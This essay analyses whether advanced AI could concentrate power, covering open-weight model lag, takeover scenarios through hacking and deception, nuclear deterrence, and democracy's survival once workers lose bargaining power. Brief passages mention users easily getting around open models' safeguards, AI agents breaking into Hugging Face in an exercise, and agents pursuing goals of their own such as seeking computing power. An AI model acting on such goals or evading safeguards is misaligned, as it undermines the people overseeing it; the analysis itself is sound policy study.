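*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and finds that the public tests understate open-weight models' lag by almost a factor of two. If that is right, the lag is closer to eight months than four.

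Hacking is the ability that governments have examined most closely. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It did about as well as a closed model from February on narrow hacking tasks, and about as well as one from the previous November on longer simulated attacks. It therefore lagged by four to seven months, compared with six to ten in AISI's earlier tests. But in April, two closed models had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen, and GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before those jumps. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

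It isn't clear that open-weight models are catching up in general. Epoch AI estimated the overall lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and in October 2026 it estimated the lag in hacking at six to seven months. These differences are small enough that the choice of tests or the timing of a few releases could explain them.

All these estimates compare models that companies have released. Developers usually have better ones that they are still testing, so the public is further behind the best AI in existence than the estimates suggest. Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, and the lag could grow quickly if they or their government decided to stop releasing them.

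### What is a few months' lead worth?

A four-month lead could be trivial or decisive, depending on how fast AI is improving. Suppose, for illustration, the usefulness of each unit of AI for gaining power doubles at a steady rate, and a group's strength is this usefulness multiplied by its computing power. If the leader's AI is A times as useful as everyone else's, the leader is stronger than all the others combined once it has more than 1/(1 + A) of the world's computing power.

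| Time for usefulness to double | Leader's advantage (A) from a four-month lead | Share of computing power needed to outmatch everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 1.12 | 47% |
| One year | 1.26 | 44% |
| Four months | 2 | 33% |
| One month | 16 | 6% |

When AI progress is slow, being ahead hardly matters, and a company would need nearly half the world's computing power to outmatch the rest. If AI became twice as useful every month, a company with 6 per cent could do it. That pace might last only a short time, but that might be long enough for the leader to outmatch the rest.

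The calculation makes domination look easier than it is, because it assumes that a better model provides strength immediately. It also makes domination look harder in one respect, because it assumes that the rest of the world would act together, which would rarely happen. American organisations already have well over half of the world's AI computing power, but they are rivals with different owners, and AI so far does only a small part of what an army does.

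The United States had a much longer lead with nuclear weapons. It was the only country that had them for four years after Hiroshima, but it did not take over the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that spies helped the Soviet Union, but that it would have built a bomb within another year or two without them. The Americans were slow to build up their arsenal and had only about a dozen bombs in 1947. Most of their leaders also didn't want to start another war. A less scrupulous government, or one with more bombs, might have tried to take over the world.

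### Could one holder dominate everyone else?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine the argument that the United States should race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who want a race usually assume that the first state to have superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption, without defending it, to show that if it is true, a race would be a terrible idea.

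One of their reasons is that whoever controls the winning AI system could also take over the winning country. A system that could defeat China's army could presumably defeat the American army too. If the official in charge of the project refused to give it up, the president could send troops to the data centre and Congress could pass a law, but neither would work against a system that could beat the troops. Elections would continue only as long as that official allowed them. It would make little difference whether a democracy or a dictatorship had won the race, except that the democracy would have more to lose.

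This scenario assumes the system is already stronger than an army. When a model finishes training, it is a set of files in a building that needs electricity, cooling and staff. Soldiers who arrived the next day could cut the power. The official would have to wait until the system controlled enough weapons, or could disable other people's. But he might not have to wait in secret, because an army eager to use the system would connect it to weapons for him.

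Building new weapons takes time even when the design is excellent. The United States had the largest industrial economy in the world, and it still took five years to go from making fewer than 3,000 military aircraft in 1939 to about 96,000 in 1944. AI might run mines and factories much faster, but it would need the mines and factories first. Hacking and deception don't have this limit, so an early attempt at domination would probably begin with hacking computers and deceiving people rather than building new fleets of drones. This is a reason to take the restrictions on hacking tools seriously.

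Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage over a nuclear power only if it destroyed that country's ability to retaliate. An attacker would have to be almost perfect. If the defender had 100 warheads and the attacker had a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others, there would still be about a 63% chance that at least one got through.

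| Chance of stopping each warhead | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Even an attacker that could stop 99 per cent of the warheads would expect to lose a city. The table would overstate the strength of deterrence, though, if the attacker could disable the system that sends launch orders, because then all the warheads might fail at once. Nuclear deterrence also doesn't protect people inside the country that has the AI. Even if it stops the United States from ruling China, it can't stop a faction in Washington from using the AI to rule Americans.

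Rivals would probably not wait for a decisive system to be finished either. If progress is gradual, they can see what is coming and build their own, or steal it. A sudden leap is more dangerous, and Katzke and Futerman think it leaves the leader with a dilemma. If a rival's espionage works, the rival keeps pace. If it fails, the rival may attack data centres and chip factories while it still can, perhaps with conventional weapons or hacking to try to keep the war small. The newsletter essay *Will AGI destabilize liberal institutions?* describes a similar prediction by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They expect a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that tries to dominate through AI can expect others to sabotage its project.

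These replies make permanent rule by one state less likely, but some do so by making war more likely. The threat of sabotage deters only if a state can tell when its rival is close to a decisive system. A government that mistook an ordinary data centre for such a project might start a war needlessly, and if it noticed a real project too late, the threat would be useless.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the great powers would do better to hold back together. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing.

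Suppose one state thinks there is a probability p that the other will hold back. It expects 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Holding back is better if p is more than one ninth, which requires very little trust. But this assumes that winning alone is worth only 2, because the winner would face war, loss of control and perhaps the end of its own political system. If a government thought winning alone was worth 9, it would need at least an even chance that its rival would hold back. At 10 or more, nothing short of certainty would be enough.

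So the disagreement is mostly about how bad winning the race would be. Katzke and Futerman argue persuasively that anyone who thinks winning would bring a decisive advantage should also fear the effects of that advantage at home. But the people who decide whether to race may expect to be in control afterwards, so they might see the concentration of power that would ruin democracy as one of the benefits of winning.

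### The United States and China in late 2026

Neither the United States nor China was close to dominating the other. The United States had most of the computing power. China was training close to half of the world's best AI researchers, according to Segal, although many of them went to work in America. Since most of the leading open-weight models were Chinese, the lag of about four months was also a rough guide to how far behind China's developers were.

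The rivalry between the United States and China had become partly a struggle over supplies. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American limits on AI chips among the main threats to relations between the two countries. China threatened countermeasures and had strong ones available. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that Beijing's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. Beijing could also limit rare earth exports again. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were friendly when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November but did not settle the dispute over chips, and that their trade truce ran only until 10 January 2027.

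Trump and Xi did discuss military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the account of Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that, according to Bessent, the two leaders agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. China's state news agency described Xi's position more vaguely, as keeping AI under human control. Outsiders would find it very hard to check whether an army was keeping such a promise. The promise would also do little to protect people whom an army might turn on, because a single loyal commander could satisfy it by approving every attack.

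The US and Chinese governments had agreed in September to hold regular talks, starting by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. They also agreed to warn each other of serious incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents. These steps are modest, but prompt warning of an accident makes a state less likely to mistake it for an attack.

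Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the United States was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up. By Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, that belief makes a Chinese attack on American data centres less likely, because a state that thinks it can still win has less reason to risk a war. But the close race also gives both sides a reason to hurry and neglect safety. If American chip controls widen the gap, China may become less able to compete and more willing to consider sabotage.

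The balance between the two countries also depends on who controls AI inside each. Segal writes that the Communist Party clearly controls China's technology companies, while the United States has not settled whether companies or the state should govern AI. He considers the Chinese arrangement a competitive advantage because it is stable. But it is bad for the balance of power inside a country, because a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon can happen only where a company can refuse the state.

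### What if everyone had it?

Spreading AI widely would make it harder for anyone to dominate, but it could also give more people the means to cause destruction. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (harmful or mixed). He asks what would happen if the urn contained a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

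In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb later turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have made the same discovery. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, governments might have banned glass and batteries, searched homes and executed people who broke the rules, and many cities would still have been lost.

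Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and people have many different motives, with a few people willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade.

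Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The reasoning about small groups requires only a very few bad people. Suppose each person with a devastating weapon has a one in ten million chance of using it in any year. The chance that somebody will use one that year is about 0.01 per cent if a thousand people have the weapon, and 63 per cent if ten million do.

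*Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom by the economist Robin Hanson, questions whether the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way. Hanson had seen no data showing a rise in the harm that small groups can do with guns, poison, germs or hacking. He also worries that making policy with extreme cases in mind will lead to bad policy. His point about data is a good one. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained chemists, and its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than it could have. But past trends may be a poor guide to the harm that small groups could do with AI, because AI might supply the skill they have lacked.

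Hacking gives an early sign of how this could happen, though the harm so far falls well short of ending civilisation. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that such models are much cheaper to run than closed ones, and that users can easily get around their safeguards.

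The same models help defenders. In July 2026, agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence developed against one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Which side gains more probably depends on the technology, since programmers can fix a browser for everyone overnight but nobody can update the human immune system that way.

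A short lag between closed and open models therefore reduces the risk of domination, which depends on how far the leader is ahead. But a model that can help someone start an epidemic is no less dangerous because a better one exists, so the lag protects against destruction only by giving defenders four to seven months to prepare. The world could easily have both problems at once, with a few companies far ahead of everyone else and dangerous older models on millions of computers.

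### The narrow corridor

Bostrom argues that only ubiquitous global surveillance would give civilisation a general defence against weapons that anyone could make. A government with that much surveillance would be very hard to resist. So sharing AI too widely could produce the concentration of power that sharing was meant to prevent.

Hammond, in his essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, worries about the earlier stage, in which a liberal government becomes too weak to protect anyone's rights. He expects AI to spread much faster through private companies than through government offices, and he thinks constitutional rights will slow governments further. In his example of a nearly perfect lie detector, the American constitution would stop the state from forcing a suspect to take the test, but an employer could secretly analyse a recording of a worker's face. Power to monitor people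 would move to private organisations that voters don't control.

It is less clear that this would weaken the state. Governments can buy information from private companies, and American agencies have bought phone location data that they would otherwise have needed a warrant to get. Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, whom Hammond also cites, found that the American federal bureaucracy grew between 1817 and 1905 as railways and telegraphs made it easier for politicians to monitor distant officials. AI should make monitoring easier still, so the same effect might strengthen governments. Hammond accepts that AI could either weaken or strengthen the state.

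Hammond connects the two dangers using *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), in which Acemoglu and Robinson argue that liberty exists only where state and society are both strong. A state that is too strong relative to society becomes despotic, while one that is too weak cannot protect people from one another. Hammond contrasts Switzerland, which is highly decentralised but has reliable laws, with Afghanistan, where a weak state left people under constant threat of violence and the Taliban gained support by offering order.

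*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) applies the theory to individual countries by using an AI model to score the strength of state and society over time. Britain and the United States stay in the corridor as both scores rise. China leaves it after 1949 and Iran after 1979, as the state becomes dominant. The Democratic Republic of the Congo scores low on both throughout. These results match Acemoglu and Robinson's judgements, but the match is weak support for the theory because the model may well have been trained on their book.

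Justin Bullock, Hammond and Séb Krier applied the theory to AI in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025). According to *Will AGI destabilize liberal institutions?*, they expect that once AI can outperform people at most work, it will push societies out of the corridor in one direction or the other. A state that automated its officials' work and watched everyone could become despotic. If companies, criminals and other groups had more capable AI than the state, its laws might stop mattering. They think governments should adopt AI while keeping human oversight and the right to appeal to a person.

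Staying in the corridor depends on state and society gaining strength at similar speeds, so the number of people who have AI is only part of the answer. An open-weight model on every laptop would not balance a government that had most of the data centres. Ten powerful companies would not protect ordinary people either if the companies agreed with one another, or if the only way to resist one was to work for another. People would be safer if the strongest systems had several independent holders that could check each other, at least some of which answered to voters. Efforts to spread power would have to aim for something like this.

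Such an arrangement might not survive a disaster. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. Within seven weeks, the United States Congress had greatly expanded the government's surveillance powers, with only one senator voting against the bill. If an attacker used an open-weight model to kill many more people, voters might demand that the government restrict the strongest AI to itself and a few trusted companies.

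## Can democratic institutions outlast the conditions that produced them?

Voters who gave a government such powers in an emergency could later elect one that would give up those powers. But this would work only if elections still decided who governed when the government no longer needed voters for much else. The third premise of the contingency claim, that institutions follow conditions, implies that elections would not go on deciding this for long.

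Institutions can survive in some form after the conditions that produced them are gone. Britain still has a monarchy more than three centuries after Parliament became stronger than the king, but the monarch now has almost no say in government. An elected parliament could survive in the same way, keeping its ceremonies but deciding little.

Elections might keep their power because anyone attempting a coup would lose too much, because citizens expect one another to resist it, because people believe in democracy, or because their interests depend on democratic rules. Advanced AI would probably affect some of these reasons more than others.

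### The cost of a coup

A party that loses an election will give up power if it expects to do better by waiting for the next election than by fighting. *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006) models this idea, which it takes from Adam Przeworski. In the model, a rich party and a poor party can keep holding elections, which the rich party wins with probability p, or either party can fight once for permanent power. The rich party would win the fight with probability q, and the fight would destroy a share α of all later income.

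The rich party accepts elections if p is at least (1 − α)q. The poor party accepts them if its chance of winning them, 1 − p, is at least (1 − α)(1 − q). The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Rich party's chance of winning a fight (q) | Share of income a fight destroys (α) | How often the rich party must win elections for both to accept them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched, costly fight | 50% | 30% | 35–65% |
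| Rich party stronger, costly fight | 90% | 30% | 63–93% |
| Rich party stronger, cheap fight | 90% | 10% | 81–91% |

In the first row, both parties can lose often and still prefer elections. In the last row, the rich party accepts elections only if it wins at least four out of five, so the poor majority could rarely govern.

Workers have sometimes made coups very hard to sustain. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. The unions called a general strike that cut off electricity and stopped the trains, many officials refused to cooperate, and Kapp gave up after four days. If machines had run the power stations and the ministries, he could have held out much longer.

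Advanced AI could therefore move a country down the table by making one side much stronger and letting production continue during a coup. It could also make fighting more destructive, since an automated economy might depend on a few data centres that opponents could sabotage. But sabotage would be harder than striking was in 1920, when workers only had to stay at home, because opponents would need access to the data centres or weapons that could reach them.

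Fearon objects that this model does not explain why anyone would hold elections. If the parties only need a fair chance of power, they could toss a coin. He thinks elections are useful because they help citizens act together.

### Knowing when to resist

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) models the protection of rights as a coordination problem. In its example, two groups of citizens each have 8 while the ruler respects their rights, and the ruler then takes 3 from each. A group that resists loses 1, and resistance stops the ruler only if both groups resist.

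| | Group B resists | Group B gives in |
|---|---|---|
| Group A resists | A has 7, B has 7 | A has 4, B has 5 |
| Group A gives in | A has 5, B has 4 | A has 5, B has 5 |

Both groups do best if both resist, but neither wants to resist alone. Group A should resist only if it thinks the chance that B will join it is more than one in three. So two countries with the same weapons and the same wealth can have very different governments, because people in one expect their neighbours to resist and people in the other don't.

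A ruler can make resistance less likely by taking from only one group at a time. If he takes only from A, B has 8 if it does nothing and 7 if it helps A resist, so B has a reason to help only if it fears being next. When economists had people play similar games in the laboratory, players acting as the ruler left both groups alone 7 per cent of the time when the groups could not communicate, and 25 to 37 per cent of the time when they could.

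A written constitution can help by specifying in advance which acts everybody should resist. Fearon argues that elections do this too. In his model, each citizen knows how the ruler has treated him but not how the ruler has treated others, and nobody notices a small protest. Without elections, the ruler can take everything, because citizens never know when enough of them are angry. With regular elections, everyone notices if the ruler cancels one, so they know when to protest. Election results also show how many people are dissatisfied.

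This protection would survive advanced AI only if mass resistance still had a reasonable chance of success. In the example above, let x be the chance that B joins and s the chance that resistance by both groups works. Group A should resist only if x times s is more than one third. If s falls to 30 per cent, A should give in even if it is certain that B will join. Fearon assumes that a large enough protest always brings down the ruler, but there might be no protest large enough to defeat an army of obedient machines.

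There may also be no obvious moment to resist. If officials gradually hand decisions to AI systems, elections can still take place on time but have less effect each year. AI might help people notice this, for instance by comparing what ministries do with what the law requires. But citizens would still have to agree on when it had gone too far, which is much harder when they lose influence slowly than when an election is cancelled.

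### Beliefs and interests

People sometimes obey political rules that nobody could enforce. George Washington declined to seek a third term as president in 1796, and no president won one until Franklin Roosevelt in 1940. For most of that time, only custom limited presidents to two terms, backed by voters and politicians who thought it was right. Roosevelt broke the custom while much of the world was at war, and Americans wrote the limit into their constitution in 1951.

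Fearon notes that liberal thinkers since John Locke have not relied on rulers to be virtuous. Power is tempting, and in a bitter contest almost any party can persuade itself that it must keep the other side out for the good of the country. So the beliefs of everyone else matter more, especially those of people who could refuse to help such a party.

Automation could make people's beliefs matter less, even if it doesn't change them. A general who believes in the constitution can protect it only while he commands forces. Voters might stay loyal to democracy for decades after their rulers stopped needing them, and the rulers might too, because they grew up with it. It is harder to see why rulers who had never depended on the public would stay loyal to democracy.

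People can protect democracy out of self-interest even if they don't much care about it. Politicians have careers to protect, pensioners want their payments, and companies want courts to enforce their contracts. *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast, 2015) argues that a lasting constitution lowers the stakes of politics for both powerful elites and ordinary citizens. Its example is the American constitution's Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes, so owners can lose an election without fearing that they will lose everything.

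Mass automation would make such a compromise harder. Strong property rights would lower the stakes for the owners of AI but raise them for people without wages or property, who might need a large share of the owners' income to live well. Companies would probably still want reliable courts after automation, but a government can provide good commercial courts without letting voters remove it, as Singapore's has largely done.

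Written rules alone have a poor record. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate that half of the democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 failed within about sixteen years. If that rate stayed constant, only about 1 in 76 would last a century. Democracy is less fragile than these figures suggest, because a country can replace its constitution and remain democratic, as France did in 1958. But the failure rate is good evidence that a constitution needs powerful people with reasons to obey it.

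### Did democracy need conscripts?

The end of conscription partly tests the third premise. If governments gave people the vote because they needed soldiers, we might expect them to have withdrawn or at least weakened it when they needed fewer.

Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960. Australia ended conscription in 1972, the United States in 1973 and France in 2001, and Germany suspended it in 2011. The American armed forces shrank from about 3.5 million people in 1968, or 1.8 per cent of the population, to about 1.3 million in the mid-2020s, or 0.4 per cent. None of these countries took the vote away from the men it no longer conscripted. Britain lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1969, when it no longer had conscripts. Over roughly the same period, the number of democracies in the world more than doubled, before the recent decline.

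These facts rule out the strongest version of the military argument, that democracy lasts only while the state needs a mass army. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has been a democracy ever since. But the worldwide numbers are weaker evidence than they appear to be, because the countries that gave up conscription were often not the ones that became democratic. Spain became a democracy in the late 1970s and kept conscription until 2001. South Korea and Taiwan had large conscript armies when they democratised.

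One interpretation is that democratic institutions outlasted their original cause, governments' need for mass armies. By the time that need ended, citizens had parties, courts and a long habit of voting, and hardly any politician would have gained by proposing to take the vote away. If this is right, democracy might also survive the end of most human work.

The other interpretation is that governments came to depend on people's work instead of their military service. Taxes in rich countries rose from about a quarter of GDP in 1965 to about a third in the 2020s, and most of that money came from people who worked. Modern industries also needed more educated workers than older ones. On this view, democracy lost one support while another grew stronger, so we can't infer that it would survive losing both.

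Taxes and social spending give evidence for each view. Scheve and Stasavage found that mass war led to heavy taxes on the rich, which suggests that these taxes should have fallen afterwards. In the United States, the top income tax rate did fall, from 70 per cent in 1980 to 28 per cent in 1988. But social spending in rich countries rose from about 15 per cent of GDP in 1980 to about 21 per cent in the early 2020s. People who no longer had to fight may have lost some influence over how much the rich paid, but they kept their pensions and hospitals. Those benefits could have survived because voters had established rights or because governments still needed workers.

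Governments also still depended partly on their citizens to fight. Ukraine abolished conscription in 2013 and brought it back the next year, after Russia seized Crimea. Lithuania restored it in 2015 and Sweden in 2017. A government with a small professional army still had reason to keep the goodwill of people it might have to call up, but an army of machines could remove that reason too.

The second interpretation seems more convincing as a warning about AI, though it doesn't show that democracy would fall. Every established democracy so far has needed its people's military service, their work, or both. The end of conscription shows that a democracy can lose one of its original supports without collapsing, and perhaps that it can come to depend on different supports from the ones it started with.

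### Are rich democracies safe?

Wealth may be one of those other supports. Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, studied 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 and found that no democracy fell in a country with an income per person above $6,055, Argentina's level in 1975, the year before its army seized power. (The figure is in 1985 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries, and is very roughly $18,000 in today's money.) Thirty-two democracies spent a combined 736 years above that level. Of the 69 democracies that were poorer, 39 collapsed.

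The risk that a democracy would collapse fell steadily as countries grew richer. In any year, it was one in eight where income was below $1,000 a person and about one in eighteen where income was between $1,001 and $2,000. Economic crises were especially dangerous for poor democracies, but rich ones went through a combined 252 years of falling income without collapsing.

Przeworski and Limongi thought that wealth helped democracies survive much more than it helped create them. Dictatorships also lasted in some rich countries, including Singapore and East Germany. This supports von Knebel's distinction between what produces democracy and what sustains it, and gives some hope that democracy could survive the loss of its original causes.

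The claim that democracies above the income threshold could expect to last forever goes further than the data can show. If the true risk of collapse were 0.4 per cent a year, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no collapses in 736 country-years. At that risk, about a third of rich democracies would fall within a century. This calculation treats each year as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

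The finding no longer holds as a strict rule in 2026. Thailand's army seized power in 2006, when by common estimates the country was about as rich as Argentina had been in 1975, and again in 2014, when it was somewhat richer. Hungary and Türkiye were well above Argentina's 1975 income level when V-Dem stopped classifying them as democracies. Whether these two cases count depends partly on definitions, because V-Dem's standard is stricter than that of Przeworski and Limongi, who mainly asked whether rulers won office in contested elections. No army has overthrown an elected government in any of the world's very richest democracies, so wealth still seems to protect considerably against coups. It may protect less against elected leaders who weaken democracy gradually. Von Knebel cites evidence that economic development makes democratic decline less likely to begin but does not help once it has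 begun.

AI could make countries much richer, but that would help democracy survive only if income itself protects it. Przeworski and Limongi suggest that it does, because people who already live well gain less from seizing everyone else's income, and a rich country takes longer to rebuild what a fight destroys.

The first part of this explanation needs a stronger assumption than it seems to, namely that each doubling of income adds less to a person's satisfaction than the one before. If every doubling added the same amount, getting all of the country's income instead of half would be worth just as much in a rich country as in a poor one, so wealth would not make seizing power less tempting. The assumption may well hold for food and houses, but less obviously for status or power over others. Automated factories might also rebuild quickly, which would weaken the second part.

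Their sample also leaves out six countries that got at least half of their income from oil. This was reasonable for their purposes, but it removed the rich countries that most resemble an economy without workers. The rich countries left in the sample all needed their workers, as did the rich democracies in Boix's count.

### *Liberalism Forever*

*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, August 2026) makes the fullest argument that democracy can adapt. Goldstein and Salib argue that markets under democratic government remain the best way to run society even after AI transforms the economy and people settle space. They think pessimists have described dangerous trends without asking how institutions would respond to them.

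Goldstein and Salib compare the pessimists to Karl Marx, who saw real problems in early industrial societies, such as low wages and the concentration of wealth, and expected them to end in crisis. But wages rose, the welfare state grew, and political power spread to more people. Nobody in Marx's time could have predicted the details. As they put it, the coal miner of the nineteenth century could become the ultrasound technician of the twentieth. They also note that Standard Oil and U.S. Steel once had enormous advantages, yet neither dominates world markets today.

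The comparison is a good warning against assuming that people will do nothing as a crisis approaches. But its relevance depends on why Marx was wrong. When he published the first volume of *Capital* in 1867, most British men could not vote. Workers later gained votes and better wages partly because employers needed them and governments feared them. If Marx was wrong because he underestimated workers' bargaining power, his mistake gives little reassurance to people who may lose that power. The comparison also leaves out liberal governments that did not adapt in time. Democracy collapsed in Italy, Germany, Austria and Spain between the world wars, and it returned to the first three only after defeat in war and foreign occupation.

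Goldstein and Salib address the possibility that the risk of revolt falls to zero, leaving elites with no special reason to share their income. One of their replies is that cheap, powerful weapons might keep citizens dangerous, but a government might respond with more surveillance instead of a fairer tax system.

They also reply that AI agents might not take the ruler's side. The agents could have goals of their own that conflict with leaders' goals, as citizens' goals do. If the agents were poor, they might want taxes and redistribution too. A ruler who replaced his soldiers with AI would then have a new group to bargain with.

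A ruler who has to bargain with AI agents might not have to bargain with anyone else. In AD 193 Rome's Praetorian Guard murdered the emperor and sold the throne to the highest bidder. The guards had plenty of power over rulers, but they used it for themselves, and ordinary Romans gained nothing. AI agents might likewise ask for computing power and legal rights for themselves, and would compete with people for the same public money. The agents would help most people only if they cared about them or needed them as allies. Developers are also trying to build systems without independent goals, which would remove this check on rulers. If they fail, people will have other reasons to fear AI agents.

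Goldstein and Salib's argument is stronger for the early stages of automation, when they and Boix expect voters who lost their jobs to demand redistribution. Elections would also let people correct mistakes without understanding the technology, because they only have to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out. A country that began automating with honest elections and independent courts would have a much better chance than one without them.

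They doubt that such a country would become like the oil states, whose governments rely on foreign money and usually own the oil. If private citizens owned the AI, the government would depend on their taxes, and they could threaten to stop production. This would give the owners power, but small shareholders would have much less of it than workers have, because they couldn't switch off a data centre on their own the way a worker can stop working.

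Goldstein and Salib expect redistribution to spread ownership more widely, so that the government would again depend on many people. But voters would have to win the redistribution first. Goldstein and Salib think that if one company owned all the AI, a democratic majority could easily take its wealth or regulate it heavily. That is true if police and courts still enforce what the majority decides. If the police and courts relied on the company's own systems, the company might hold the actual power despite the majority's formal authority. Goldstein and Salib accept that democracy could work very differently depending on who owns the AI.

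Much of *Liberalism Forever* also argues that democracy is desirable, not that it will survive. It says that democracy corrects errors, allows people with different values to compromise, and encourages leaders to provide public goods. These benefits might persuade citizens to defend democracy, but they don't show that a leader who could rule without it would choose to keep it. As Fearon points out, elections can have good effects only if the people who control the government want to hold them and everyone accepts the results. The parts of the paper that deal with incentives mostly assume that a leader still needs a majority to stay in office, an assumption that the third premise puts in doubt.

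The same difficulty affects their proposals for AI voters. They warn that if every AI had a vote, whoever could afford the most computing power could create enough voters to win any election. They suggest denying the vote to AI systems that merely serve a particular person, or capping AIs' share of the vote, and writing such rules into the constitution. They argue that all parties should prefer these rules if the outcome of a race to create voters is uncertain and the race could ruin democracy for everyone. But a party that already had most of the computing power would be much more certain about who would win, and so would have less reason to agree.

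## Can people secure their position before their bargaining power falls?

Rules about AI voters, like most other protections against the effects of advanced AI, are easiest to agree on while nobody knows who would gain by breaking them. In late 2026 governments still needed their people's work and taxes, so voters could demand guarantees. But those guarantees would have to bind people who might later be strong enough to ignore them.

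In the bargaining model of democratisation, citizens with temporary bargaining power asked for the vote because they couldn't trust promises of money. Citizens who now have the vote need something that would protect it after they lose their bargaining power.

States face the same problem when they expect a rival to overtake them. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have shared. One of his answers is that a rising state may offer generous terms today but can't commit to keeping them, because it will have every reason to demand better ones once it is stronger. The declining state may therefore attack early, even if it never expects its rival to attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later.

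Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growing Russian army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for peace, but nobody could have held it to that promise ten years later. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war, but was not enough to cause the war by itself.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) finds the same mechanism in civil wars, coups and Acemoglu and Robinson's account of democratisation. In each case, a side that is temporarily strong uses its strength to secure a share before it weakens. It can do this without violence. For example, a party that expects to lose office may protect a policy with bureaucratic rules that its successors will find hard to undo.

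### An example with two periods

Suppose citizens and the owners of AI divide an income of 100 in each of two periods (the numbers are the author's own). Citizens would have a 70 per cent chance of winning an all-out conflict in the first period, but only a 5 per cent chance in the second. The winner takes everything from then on, and the conflict destroys a fifth of the income in each remaining period.

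If citizens fight in the first period, they can expect 0.7 × 80 = 56 in each period. If they wait, fighting in the second period would be worth only 0.05 × 80 = 4 to them, so the owners will pay them no more than 4.

| | Citizens, first period | Citizens, second period | Citizens' total | Owners' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens fight at once | 56 | 56 | 112 | 48 |
| Owners give as much as they credibly can | 100 | 4 | 104 | 96 |
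| Both sides sign a deal that somebody can enforce | 60 | 60 | 120 | 80 |
| Citizens keep a 40 per cent chance of winning later | 85 | 32 | 117 | 83 |

Citizens do better by fighting even if the owners hand over all of the first period's income. A deal would be better for everyone than a fight if it could be enforced, but nobody will be able to enforce it against the owners in the second period.

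In the last row, citizens keep something that gives them a 40 per cent chance of winning later, so the owners will have to pay them 32 in the second period and both sides can avoid the fight. Fearon argues that a rising state can similarly gain by limiting its own new strength or transferring some of it, because its rival then has less reason to attack. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too.

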